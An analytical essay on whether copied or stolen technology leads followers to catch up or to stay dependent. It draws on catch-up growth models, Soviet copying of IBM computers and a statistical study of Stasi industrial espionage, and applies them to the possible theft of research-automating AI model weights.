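# Does copied technology bring lasting progress or lasting dependence? The historical evidence and what it says about stolen research-automating AI

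## What it means for copied technology to compound or to create dependence

A state or firm copies a technology when it adopts one that someone else developed first. The leader is the party that first has the technology, and the follower is the party that copies it. Some followers have gone on to innovate at the frontier, the best level of a technology reached anywhere at a given time. Others stayed a fixed distance behind it, and some came to need each new foreign design. If a rival stole an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can itself do AI research, would the rival gain a lasting increase in speed, or a copy that soon falls behind?

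A thief would take the model's weights. These are the numbers, learned in training, that encode the model's core capabilities, according to RAND, an American research organisation. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable computers can run the model. The weights are stored as an ordinary file. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that those of the top open models, which anyone may download, come to about one terabyte. A research-automating AI can do much of the work of AI researchers, including work on its own successors. IFP, a Washington think tank, divides that work into software engineering (writing the code for experiments and training runs) and research taste (deciding which experiments are worth trying). Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of both by 2028.

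The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. Forecasts of what a theft would bring therefore rest on argument, and they differ. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that stolen internal models could help Chinese developers build the next generation and reach long-term parity with the United States. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says a thief could skip the research behind the weights and erase years of a leader's advantage. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that speeds up AI research fivefold, and thinks that stealing it would make it much easier for a lagging country to leapfrog the leader. Leapfrogging would take more than the theft, however, because the leader would still have the same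 model and the same fivefold speedup.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, China steals an advanced AI model and still falls behind. Its spies take the weights of Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of algorithmic progress at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Six months later the Chinese developer has the model running and has trained it further, but it progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks computing power. Meanwhile, OpenBrain has used its own copies of Agent-2 to build Agent-3. China is two months behind, the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink, and from then on China has to train its own models. In the same scenario, Russia routinely steals algorithmic secrets but gains little from them because it has no notable AI project of its own. The scenario is guesswork about events that have not happened, but it illustrates the disputed question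 of whether having a product, even one this capable, gives a follower the means to make the next one.

### Product and know-how

*Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman 1979) defines technology as "the know-how required to define, design, build, maintain, and use a product". By this definition, the end product is not technology, and handing one over generally counts as technology transfer only if the product reveals some of the know-how behind it. Some know-how is tacit, meaning that people have it but have not written it down. Even using a product can take considerable know-how. Goodman quotes a 1977 Soviet press account of an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan that had run an expensive ES-1020 computer for three years in a room without air conditioning. The machine kept overheating and worked three hours a day, against a norm of fifteen.

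Congressional Research Service (1982), in material on the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology, uses a broader definition than Goodman's. It includes critical materials, key manufacturing and test equipment, and end products needed to develop and make modern weapons. This breadth suits officials deciding which exports to block, because a good machine tool raises a factory's output even if no one there could design one. But *Selling the Russians the Rope?* recounts that critics of American export controls in the 1970s thought the controls focused too closely on products and let skills, techniques and know-how through. Goodman's narrower definition is more useful for studying lasting effects, since know-how is what a follower keeps once deliveries end. The broader definition is a reminder that a copied design also needs complementary inputs, such as materials, machine tools, suppliers,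 skilled staff or computing power.

In AI, the weights are the product. The know-how is what *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques, methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems. A developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and an employee can give one away in conversation. Weights do reveal some of the methods used to make them. Banerjee thinks they reveal little beyond the architecture, unless the company trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case a thief could learn more by asking the model.

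A thief who lacked the know-how would fall further behind each year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. If that rate held, a thief who learned nothing new for two years would miss three halvings and need about eight times the leader's computing power to train a model of the same quality.

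Still, Goodman's distinction is harder to apply to an AI that automates research. A stolen mainframe could not design its successor, and the engineers who might have designed one stayed with their employer. A stolen AI comes without the notes on how it was trained, but it can do some of the work its makers do. The main uncertainty in applying any historical case to AI is how far that work can replace the missing know-how.

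### Channels of copying

Followers have obtained technology in several ways. Theft covers espionage by states and the taking of trade secrets by firms. Reverse engineering means taking a product apart or studying how it behaves to learn how to make an equivalent. In licensing, the owner sells permission to make the product, often with drawings and instruction. Followers also hire people who have worked with the technology, who bring their tacit knowledge with them. In compulsory licensing, a government lets others use a patented invention without the owner's consent, usually for a fee.

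AI has added a new way to copy technology, called distillation, in which a developer prompts someone else's model and trains its own on the answers. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, describes distillation as one of three ways Chinese developers work around export controls on chips. The other two are industrial espionage and trying to get more computing power by smuggling chips, renting them or making them domestically.

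Real programmes mix the channels, and the Soviet bloc's family of IBM-compatible computers, known as Ryad, drew on nearly all of them. The participating countries read the open literature, employed Western consultants, and made some peripheral equipment under foreign licence. They also legally bought some IBM System/360 machines, which entitled them to join IBM's main user group. With enough effort, covert buyers could obtain whole IBM systems. Goodman judged the covert part helpful, and added that the information sought "was not extraordinarily difficult to obtain". Because Ryad drew on so many channels, it is hard to separate the stolen share from the rest.

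That is one reason to count lawful copying as evidence. Another is that, once they have the design, the thief and the licensee face much the same work. Both have to make it run with local parts and staff, then decide whether to improve it or wait for the next one. Goodman notes that the American firm RCA copied the System/360 architecture before the Soviet bloc did, and that Japanese companies had the most success copying it. Copying the same architecture therefore led to different results, which suggests that the follower's own circumstances matter as much as how it obtained the design.

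Lawful technology transfers make copying look easier than it would be for a thief. A licensor will answer questions, and may also train the licensee's engineers and sell spare parts. A thief gets none of this help, may have to hide the material from most of its own engineers, and can expect the victim to tighten security afterwards. Cases where licensees failed to learn despite having help are therefore strong evidence against easy gains from theft, while cases where they succeeded are weaker evidence in favour.

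### Three outcomes and how to recognise them

Copied technology compounds when it raises the follower's own rate of innovation, so that the gain grows after the copying stops. In a lagging copy, the follower advances at the leader's pace but stays roughly the same distance behind. A follower is dependent when it cannot make the next generation without copying again or relying on foreign supply.

The gap in years between leader and follower is the easiest thing to measure. Suppose a leader brings out new generations of a machine in 2000, 2005 and 2010, and a follower copies the first by 2006. A follower whose copying compounds might match the second generation in 2009 and the third in 2011, narrowing the gap from six years to four and then to one. A lagging copier matches them in 2011 and 2016 and stays six years behind. A dependent follower can produce the same dates as long as foreign designs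 keep coming. If the designs stop after the second generation, the follower never matches the third, and the gap widens by a year every year.

| Outcome | Gap in years | Who designs the next generation | When foreign designs stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | Shrinks, and may reverse | The follower's own engineers, with features the leader lacks | Progress continues |
| Lagging copy | Roughly constant | The follower's engineers, along a path the leader has already tested | Progress continues, perhaps more slowly |
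| Dependence | Roughly constant while supply lasts | The leader, or a foreign supplier | The next generation fails or comes very late |

The gap alone doesn't show whether a copier is dependent or merely behind, so much of the judgment depends on the other two records. Design papers, patents and the technical details of a product can show where its ideas came from. By 1979, for instance, the Soviet bloc was working on a second Ryad series that was plainly meant to duplicate IBM's next family, the System/370. A more direct test is what happens when an embargo, a quarrel between allies or the arrest of a spy ring interrupts supply. The results need careful interpretation, because an embargo often stops materials and components as well as designs, and a factory may then stop production even though its engineers know what to do.

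A follower can also become more capable and more dependent at once. Goodman found that the Soviet bloc had much greater computing capability of its own than in the past, but that its industry was also more dependent on the West and had little choice but to see what the United States did before taking its next step. The three labels are therefore more useful when applied to a particular product or component at a particular time than to a whole country.

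With AI, a lag measured in calendar time can understate how far behind the copier is. In *AI 2027* the thief trails by only two months, but by then the leader's algorithms are improving at 25 times the ordinary rate, so the lag amounts to about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress. When the leader speeds up, the gap in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

### Why a verdict needs a counterfactual and a date

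None of these records shows what the copying itself achieved. Working that out requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened to the follower without copying. A follower that closes the gap might have closed it anyway, and one that stays behind might have done worse if it hadn't copied.

Whether copying IBM helped Soviet computing depends heavily on what it is compared with. Soviet engineers had their first stored-program computer working in 1951, two years after the British and before anyone else in continental Europe, so an independent path was not absurd. But the first compatible family they designed themselves, the Ural-10 series of 1965, sold poorly even though the need for computers was growing. Goodman doubts that the factory made more than 1,000 machines, against more than 35,000 of IBM's System/360s by 1970. Copying IBM looks like an advance compared with the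 Ural, but it looks less good when compared with IBM's own work, because the Soviet bloc took as long to adapt IBM's system as IBM had taken to create it. A third comparison is with Western Europe and Japan, which let American firms in and built up domestic industries in contact with them.

Weak innovation may also cause copying. Russian rulers have imported foreign know-how since Peter the Great to make up for weak innovation at home, according to *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*, part of a 1979 study for the US Congress. If weak innovation led to the copying, finding the two together does not prove that copying crowded out domestic research by drawing away money and people or weakening the incentive to do it.

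Current claims about Chinese AI often don't test what would happen without copying. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the core of those companies' development strategy and says that it shortens their timelines and cuts their costs. This is in effect a claim that the companies depend on American models, but nobody has yet seen what they would build without those models' outputs. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, by the America First Policy Institute, notes that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a few months since early 2025. The institute thinks a cycle of copying explains such a regular gap better than independent work does, and suggests that without distillation the American lead might be far larger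 than seven months. Perhaps so, but a steady gap would also appear if Chinese developers did their own research at a similar pace with fewer chips.

The date of the assessment matters as much, because a follower can look strong just after it absorbs a large batch of foreign designs and weak while its engineers are still learning. An observer in 1951 would have placed Soviet computing close to the state of the art. By the mid-1960s the American lead was overwhelming. In 1979 Goodman thought one could reasonably argue that the Soviet bloc had, in effect, the second-largest computer company in the world, with long-term prospects that were "fairly bright". Each judgement was defensible at the time, but none settles how the copying turned out.

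### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence answers the whole question. Growth theory describes when a copier catches up, stalls or loses the incentive to do its own research. Statistical studies compare many industries that received different amounts of stolen information, and can estimate the average effect on productivity for the years with data. Natural experiments, in which some factories got only foreign machines and others also got instruction, come closest to separating the effect of the product from the effect of the know-how.

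Archival histories show what spies delivered and what engineers did with it, usually for one programme at a time. Intelligence assessments record what the leader's government believed it was losing, but often contain little about how the follower used it. Production and trade data can show that a country that builds its own aircraft still imports the engines. Industry histories cover mostly lawful copiers, over enough decades to show which of them reached the frontier. Court records and company results allow stolen secrets to be compared with later products and sales, but only for thieves who were caught and sued.

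## Theory: how copying can speed up a follower or hold it back

Most of the theory of copying comes from economists who wanted to know why some poor countries catch up with rich ones and others don't. A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy, but it usually has less of the knowledge needed to use what it copies. A short equation can combine these two effects and show how a burst of copying changes a follower's position, both while it lasts and afterwards.

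### The advantage of backwardness

The idea that a late start can help comes from Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), he argued that a backward country doesn't simply retrace the path of the countries ahead of it, and that its industry may grow at a different speed. Barsby lists Gerschenkron's claims about nineteenth-century Europe, and the first is that the more backward a country was just before its industrial spurt, the faster its manufacturing then grew.

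Gerschenkron expected the most backward economies to depend on advanced foreign techniques, build large plants and use a lot of capital (Fishlow 2003, *Alexander Gerschenkron*). A latecomer could skip the work of inventing the techniques, but it still had to pay for them and find people to run them. In Germany large banks supplied the capital, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state had to do much more.

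Backwardness was therefore an opportunity that a country could miss. Fishlow notes that failures of development were not central to Gerschenkron's theory, although Gerschenkron did treat Austria as one. Fishlow also notes that he paid little attention to the groups competing to control the state. Both gaps matter for a theory of copying because a government may be able to obtain foreign designs but unable to make its factories use them.

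### What a copier needs to know already

A copier needs absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined in *Absorptive Capacity* as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. This ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. Earlier studies had found that firms with their own research and development (R&D) made better use of outside information, and Cohen and Levinthal suggested that absorptive capacity might be a by-product of that R&D.

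If doing research keeps a follower's engineers able to understand stolen technology, closing its laboratories to save money will make whatever its spies bring in later less useful. Good spies could replace the laboratories only if research produced nothing but inventions.

Spies also can't deliver everything, because some know-how is tacit. Robinson (2024), in *Tacit Knowledge and Intelligence Analysis*, takes this concept from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied it to nuclear weapons in 1995. Their definition, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes, allows that some tacit knowledge may be impossible to put into words. A spy can ask an engineer to write down a trick that nobody has recorded, but a skill that no one can describe spreads only when people who have it move, or through long practice.

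Even the inventors of a technology can misjudge how much of this knowledge they need. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, because the work there would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually had several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering design that the physicists had underestimated. A thief who had the same physics but no such staff could easily underestimate that work too.

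The date a technology reaches a country is therefore a weak indicator of how much the country gets from it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) compares how technologies spread across rich and poor countries over two centuries. The delay before a new technology arrives has fallen faster in poor countries than in rich ones. But the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use a technology is larger for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago.

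### A model of catching up

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, started from the observation that better educated American farmers tended to adopt new techniques sooner. They distinguished the best technology available in theory from the technology in use, and assumed that a certain share of the gap between the two closes each year. That share is larger where people are better educated. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, use a version with a separate term for what the follower invents itself.

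Let T be the leader's level of technology and A the follower's. The leader's level grows at rate g. The follower improves its own technology at rate i through its own research, and each year it also closes a share c of the gap between itself and the leader. Its yearly gain is then:

iA + c(T − A)

Suppose g is 5%, i is 1% and c is 4%, and the leader starts at 100 and the follower at 50. In the first year the follower gains 0.5 from its own research, which is 1% of 50, and 2 from copying, which is 4% of the gap. The follower rises to 52.5 and the leader to 105. Both have grown by 5%, so the follower is still at half the leader's level.

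The same reasoning works for any values. Dividing the yearly gain by A gives the follower's growth rate, i + c(T/A − 1). Write x for the follower's relative level, A/T. The relative level stops changing when the follower grows as fast as the leader:

i + c(1/x − 1) = g

Solving for x gives:

x = c / (c + g − i)

When a follower is below this level, its gap with the leader is large relative to its own size, so copying makes it grow faster than the leader. Above this level, it has less left to copy and grows more slowly than the leader. Either way, it moves back toward x. The formula applies as long as i is no higher than g. If the two are equal, x is 1 and the follower catches up with the leader. If the follower's own research runs faster than g, it overtakes the leader.

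Every follower with some copying and i below g ends up growing at the leader's rate, whether it copies well or badly. Acemoglu (2007), in *Advanced Economic Growth*, concludes that slow diffusion of technology makes countries differ in income levels but not necessarily in growth rates. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, find the same in a fuller model in which firms choose how much to spend on adopting technology. Better absorptive capacity moves a country closer to the frontier but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. A steady gap alone therefore can't show how much research the follower does.

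### Higher levels and faster rates

The next table keeps g at 5% and varies the other two rates. "Years behind" is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The last column gives the relative level ten years after a settled follower stops copying entirely, as it might under a complete embargo.

| Case | c | i | Settled level x | Years behind | Ten years after copying stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
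| Starting values | 4% | 1% | 0.50 | 14 | 0.34 |
| Copying doubles | 8% | 1% | 0.67 | 8 | 0.45 |
| Copying doubles, own research ends | 8% | 0% | 0.62 | 10 | 0.37 |
| Copying returns to its old rate, own research does not | 4% | 0% | 0.44 | 16 | 0.27 |
| Own research triples | 4% | 3% | 0.67 | 8 | 0.55 |
| Own research matches the leader's growth | 4% | 5% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Either doubling the copying or tripling the follower's own research brings the follower to two-thirds of the leader's level. Once copying stops, the follower that does more of its own research gains on the other by about 2% a year, so its technology is 22% better after ten years. A higher i keeps improving a follower's technology even when there is nothing left to copy and a higher c no longer helps.

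A single theft changes neither rate. Suppose a follower at the starting values steals a set of designs, gets them working and jumps from 0.50 to 0.80 of the leader's level. The gap is now a quarter of the follower's own level, so copying adds 1% a year instead of 4%. With another 1% from its own research, the follower grows at 2% a year while the leader grows at 5%, so it begins to slip back.

Acemoglu's lecture gives the speed at which the follower approaches its settled level. The follower's relative level, x, changes each year by c − (c + g − i)x, so any distance from the settled level shrinks at the rate c + g − i. At the starting values that rate is 8% a year, which halves the distance about every 9 years (ln 2 / 0.08). The follower therefore falls from 0.80 to 0.65 after 9 years, 0.58 after 17 and 0.54 after 26. To stay at 0.80, it would have to quadruple its rate of copying to 16%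 or raise its own research from 1% to 4%.

After 9 years the follower's technology is still 30% better than it would have been without the theft. In a war or a race to enter a market, a temporary gain may be all the follower wants. The jump will be smaller and come later if the follower's engineers lack the tacit knowledge needed to use the designs.

### How copying can displace research

Doubling the copying raises x from 0.50 to 0.62, even when it ends the follower's own research. But if the supply of foreign designs later falls back to its old rate and the research does not recover, x drops towards 0.44. It takes about 12 years to fall below the original 0.50, so a government that judged the policy after a decade would still think it had gained.

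A follower may have sensible reasons to neglect its own research. Benhabib and Spiegel consider a country with a fixed supply of skilled people who can either invent or copy. Copying yields more the further the country is behind the leader, while the return to inventing doesn't depend on the gap. In the simplest case, everyone should copy until the country reaches a certain fraction of the leader's level, and then switch to inventing. If the two activities are equally productive at half the leader's level, the switch comes at that point. If spying doubled the return to copying, the switch would come at two-thirds.

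That calculation leaves out Cohen and Levinthal's point that doing research makes a firm better at copying. If a follower stopped inventing, c could fall too. If c fell to 3% with i at zero, x would settle at 0.38. Economists have looked for this kind of crowding out in the records of East German espionage.

Other followers may keep copying after they should have switched to innovation. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a model in which countries far from the frontier concentrate on adoption and those near it on innovation. They cite earlier work by Acemoglu and others in which large established firms are powerful enough to prevent the switch. A country where this happened could be dependent even though it had the engineers to do its own research.

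### What the model leaves out

Nelson and Phelps called their models "partial" and "excessively simple", and some of the simplifications favour the follower. In the basic version, copying adds more to growth the further a country falls behind, so a country that copies at all can't keep falling behind forever. Benhabib and Spiegel compare this with a logistic version, in which a large technology gap makes copying harder. The follower's growth rate becomes i + c(1 − x), where i is growth from its own innovation and x is its technology level as a fraction of the leader's. Copying can therefore never add more than c a year. If i + c is less than the leader's growth rate, g, the follower falls further behind forever.

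The starting values lie on that line, since 4% and 1% add up to 5%. In the logistic version, the follower falls to a third of the leader's level in 25 years and a quarter in 50, instead of settling at half. If it lost its own research, it would drop below the line and would not recover with time.

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, using total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. The data favoured the logistic version. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per person in 1960 to catch up with the United States in TFP growth. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 grew more slowly than the United States over the next 35 years. This result is limited evidence for the threshold, because the threshold was estimated from the same data, and Benhabib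 and Spiegel said that the comparison was not a formal test. Average schooling is also a poor guide to what a state can do if it can gather its best engineers into one programme.

The effect of one theft usually fades, but it can last when there is a threshold. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a case in which countries below a certain relative level become much worse at absorbing foreign technology. Countries above that threshold settle at the usual relative level, while those below it may settle far lower or keep falling. A theft large enough to lift a follower over the threshold, and keep it there while it learned, could change its position permanently.

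The threshold for catching up may also move. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes (2004) model modern R&D as a method that requires entrepreneurs to have a minimum level of skill, which rises as the frontier advances. A follower whose skills stood still could then lose the ability to do modern R&D. Some scholars of military technology similarly argue that modern weapons have become too complex to copy easily. In the catch-up model, this would mean that c falls as the frontier advances.

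Foreign technology may also suit the follower badly. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research finding that breeders develop crop seeds to resist their own region's pests, and that these seeds spread less to countries with different pests. This mismatch may explain up to 20% of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries. A stolen factory design can also suit the follower badly if the follower lacks the other inputs it requires.

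The model also holds the leader's growth rate, g, fixed. In reality copying can cut the profits that pay for innovation, and the leader may then innovate less. If g fell from 5% to 4%, the follower at the starting values would move closer to the frontier, from 0.50 to 0.57, even if its own research and copying had not improved, because the frontier would be advancing more slowly.

Finally, the model treats copying and research separately, but a stolen research-automating AI could raise i directly. Suppose the AI makes research five times as fast, as in Banerjee's example, and does so for both the leader and the follower, so g rises to 25% and i to 5%. If the follower still closes only 4% of the gap each year, it settles at 0.17 of the leader's level, compared with 0.14 if it had not stolen the AI. If the AI also makes its copying five times as fast, the follower settles at 0.50, where it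 began, and the half-life of the gain from any further theft falls to less than two years. To end up closer to the leader than it started, the follower would have to get more out of the AI than the leader did, or the leader would have to hold back from using it.

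## A statistical study of espionage: East Germany's Stasi, 1970 to 1989

East Germany's spies kept a log of what they delivered, which provides unusually good evidence on whether copying raises productivity and whether it displaces research. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) compared this log with the productivity of East and West German industry. They estimated that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German total factor productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. They also found that sectors receiving more stolen information later filed fewer patents.

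### The spies' records

After the Second World War, Western governments restricted exports to the communist bloc, first of weapons technology and later of many industrial goods with possible military uses. East Germany came to rely on the Stasi, its Ministry for State Security, to get round the restrictions. Most informants were engineers and other salaried employees of Western organisations, often in mid-level posts. *The Stasi spies in science*, published in Physics Today, reports that Kristie Macrakis, a historian at Georgia Tech, used files obtained by the CIA to estimate that about 40% of the Stasi's sources in West German companies, universities and research institutes stole scientific and technical secrets.

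Stasi evaluators recorded the date, source and subject keywords of each item, then passed the material to state enterprises and laboratories. The 2017 working paper version of Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* reports 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. Half of the informants supplied four items or fewer. The most productive informant, at the East German embassy in Washington, sent 5,344.

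Glitz and Meyersson assigned the 2,000 most common keywords, where they could, to 16 industrial sectors. An item tagged "chemistry" and "optoelectronics" counted for both chemicals and electronics. About four-fifths of the items fell into at least one sector. Electronics, which included computers and office machines, had 100,279 items, three times as many as chemicals, the next largest sector.

### How the comparison works

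For each sector, Glitz and Meyersson estimated TFP in both countries from output, employment and investment. They measured the gap as the logarithm of West German TFP divided by East German TFP, so that a fall of 0.05 means the gap has narrowed by about 5%. Their main equation is, in words:

change in gap = ρ × (stolen items / output) + η × (patent gap) − θ × (present gap) + sector effect + year effect

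The change in the gap covers the next three years, and the stolen items and patents cover the previous three. The sector effect accounts for each sector's usual trend, and the year effect removes anything that moved all sectors equally. If ρ is negative, a sector's gap tended to narrow more after unusually heavy spying.

In the working paper, ρ is −0.049, which means that one extra item per million euros of output narrowed the gap by about 5% over the next three years. Sectors received an average of 1.5 items per million euros, with a standard deviation of 1.4. An increase of one standard deviation narrowed the gap by about 7%.

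This correlation could mislead in two ways. When West German firms invented more, spies had more to steal just as the gap was widening, which would make spying look less useful than it was. But if planners sent spies to industries that were about to catch up, some of the progress attributed to spying would have happened anyway.

Glitz and Meyersson therefore used two instruments, sources of variation in spying that should be unrelated to a sector's prospects. The first is the flow of information from informants already active in 1970, calculated as if each had kept the same share of deliveries and the same mix of subjects as in that year. Later changes in the Stasi's priorities therefore cannot affect how this flow divides among sectors. The second uses productive informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they retired, lost their jobs or risked exposure. Their departure reduced the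 flow to some sectors for reasons that probably had little to do with East German plans. This instrument would fail if West German counterintelligence concentrated on industries about to make rapid progress, but they found no evidence that it did.

The online appendix to Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* gives these estimates for the published version. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if spying had no effect. The method used to calculate it suits a study with only 16 sectors.

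| Estimate | Effect on the gap of one item per million euros of output | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, three-year periods | −0.052 | 0.011 |
| Instrument: informants active in 1970 | −0.072 | 0.150 |
| Instrument: informants who stopped | −0.120 | 0.149 |
| Ordinary regression, one-year periods | −0.032 | 0.110 |
| Ordinary regression, five-year periods | −0.034 | 0.301 |

Both instruments give larger effects than the ordinary regression, so there is no sign that the Stasi chose industries that were going to catch up anyway. But neither estimate is precise enough to rule out zero effect by the usual standards. The evidence that spying raised productivity is good for a historical study, though it depends heavily on the ordinary regression.

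A placebo test checked for the same relationship between East German spying and the productivity gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries. Spying should not explain those gaps, because East Germany did not share the stolen secrets with these countries. The estimate for the 18 countries together was −0.015, compared with −0.038 for East Germany in the same specification, and was not statistically different from zero. Among the individual countries, only Luxembourg's estimate was significant even by a loose standard, and it had the opposite sign. The test is reassuring but not decisive, because the margin of error around −0.015 includes the East German figure.

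### How much the spying was worth

The working paper puts East German TFP in 1989 at about 35% of the West German level. Applying the published estimate to that figure gives about 30% without the spying.

The working paper estimated a smaller gain. It found that without espionage the log gap would have been 0.061 wider and the East-to-West ratio about 6% lower. That simulation used a separate estimate of the effect on East German growth, about half the size of the main one, and assumed that East German firms would have filed more patents without stolen information. The sector simulations in the published appendix use the larger estimate from the main equation, which probably explains much of the difference. ITIF's *Industrial Espionage Reduced Productivity Gap* (2020) quotes 10.3% from another draft. The size of the gain is therefore much less certain than it appears from the 13.3% figure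 alone, but in every version it is positive and small compared with the remaining gap.

The spying was also cheap. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that it raised East German output by about 4.6 billion euros in 1988. A former head of the foreign intelligence service said its yearly operating budget in the late 1980s was 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. That budget leaves out whatever factories and laboratories spent to make the stolen material useful.

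Electronics received the most stolen information, but its productivity gap with West Germany still widened. In the working paper, East German TFP in electronics fell from 21% of the West German level in 1972 to 19% in 1989, and without spying it would have fallen further, to 15%.

Even that may be too generous, because the simulation applies the same effect per item to every sector. When Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the size of the initial gap, an item had the most effect where the gap was smallest (−0.388) and the least where it was largest (−0.032, not distinguishable from zero). Electronics was among the industries furthest behind.

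Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers in the more advanced sectors were better able to use what they received, as the idea of absorptive capacity predicts. But judging by the averages in the appendix, the sectors with the smallest gaps were mostly food, petroleum and coking, mining and utilities, not high technology. These industries received only about 0.2 items per million euros of output, compared with more than five in electronics. An item may have been worth more to these industries partly because the Stasi sent them so few and their engineers had not yet used the best ideas.

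Most of what the Stasi took seems to have been worth little. It began grading items for quality in 1980, and rated only 2.8% of graded items "very valuable". The estimated effect of one of these was about 70 times that of an average item. Items graded "valuable" or "average", which made up nine-tenths of the graded material, had no detectable effect. The grades were an imperfect guide, since low-rated items also appeared to help, but the result suggests that the number of files taken is a poor measure of a spying campaign's value.

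### Less research at home

East German patenting fell as theft increased, whereas compounding requires it to rise. In the published appendix, each extra stolen item was followed by 0.144 fewer East German patent applications, or about one fewer for every seven items (p = 0.047). With the informants active in 1970 as the instrument, the loss rises to about one application for every four items (p = 0.002). On that test, the evidence that spying reduced patenting is stronger than the evidence that it raised productivity.

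Patents may have fallen more than research did, because engineers who spend a year adapting a Western machine might learn a great deal and still have nothing new to patent. Yet the Stasi itself estimated that its spying had saved the economy about 75 million marks in research spending, according to Macrakis's history, so spying probably did replace some research.

How much this mattered depends on how much the lost research would have contributed. In the working paper's simulation, giving up espionage would have led to extra patenting that offset about a quarter of the lost productivity. By that estimate, spying still left East Germany better off in 1989. But the estimate assumes a weak link between patents and later productivity that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

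In *Overcoming barriers to technology transfer* (2024), Hipp, Jindra and Medase say they think this understates the value of East German research. They object that Glitz and Meyersson counted patent applications only from the large state-owned industrial groups, leaving out research institutes, and had to estimate the capital stock. Using other data on ten industries, they found that inventions contributed about as much to productivity in East Germany as in West Germany. If they are right, crowding out did more harm than the simulation allows for.

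The gains also show little sign of having grown after delivery. The working paper estimates θ at 0.589, which means that when a sector's gap is narrower than usual, nearly six-tenths of the improvement disappears within three years. Errors in measuring productivity make this fading look faster than it is, because a mistaken jump in one year vanishes in the next. Still, the effect per item is smaller over five-year periods than over three-year ones, although the five-year estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive. The evidence fits a lagging copier that needed steady deliveries better than it fits compounding gains.

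### Did the programme succeed?

Macrakis had already studied the same database and judged the programme a failure. She argued that science needed openness, which the secrecy of espionage prevented, and that East German innovation suffered as money went into stealing technology. In *Seduced by Secrets*, she argues that the Stasi overestimated the power of secrets. In comments to *Science* in 2017, reprinted by OODA Loop, she credited the spies with early successes, including the reverse engineering of IBM's System/360, but called the later computing effort "a fiasco".

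Glitz and Meyersson agree that East Germany's own research suffered, but reply that the programme "can by all means be viewed as a success" once all the stolen information is counted. The two sides are judging it by different standards. The spying made East German industry more productive than it would otherwise have been, but the country's leaders had wanted to lead the world in computer technology. Meyersson told *Science* that espionage is "a way to keep up" and "not a strategy to become a world leader".

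### The one-megabit chip

The leadership adopted that ambition in the 1970s, put large sums into microchips, and had the Stasi infiltrate firms such as IBM and Siemens. The optics company Carl Zeiss Jena and the Dresden computer maker Robotron were two of the main users of the stolen material. The Stasi opened a branch office inside Zeiss and supplied the company with material worth more than 8 million West German marks between 1977 and 1989.

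On 27 November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, the head of Zeiss, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip, which stores about a million bits. An informant code-named Zelter delivered information on manufacturing highly integrated circuits in May 1988, and a sample memory chip followed in June. In September another informant, Joker, obtained the technology for the one-megabit chip. The Stasi recorded Biermann's request as partly fulfilled. Robotron also asked for information on the chip and received some.

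According to Macrakis, the chip effort required far more spending on spies and embargoed goods than earlier copying had. Zeiss presented samples of its own chip in September 1988, but East Germany never mass-produced it.

German unification in 1990 then cut off the supply of secrets. Robotron broke up, and its successors had to compete with Western firms that had spent decades doing their own research. Glitz and Meyersson presume that East Germany's investment in espionage lost much of its value at that point. Some of the engineers' skills kept their value longer. Siemens and the American chipmaker AMD built factories in Dresden during the 1990s and hired locally, although they brought their own technology and received large subsidies.

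The chip programme therefore did not last, and while it ran it came close to dependence. Its collapse is weaker evidence against copying than it looks, because unification also exposed East German firms to Western competition and the West German currency within months. Firms that had designed everything themselves might have collapsed too. Glitz and Meyersson leave open whether reliance on espionage contributed to East Germany's poor performance after 1990.

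### What the sector data cannot show

The year effects remove any benefit or harm that spread evenly across industry. If a culture of secrecy made all East German research worse, as Macrakis argues, the regression could not detect it. If planners took engineers and money from other industries to exploit stolen chip designs, the regression would compare electronics with those weakened industries and make the spying look more productive than it was.

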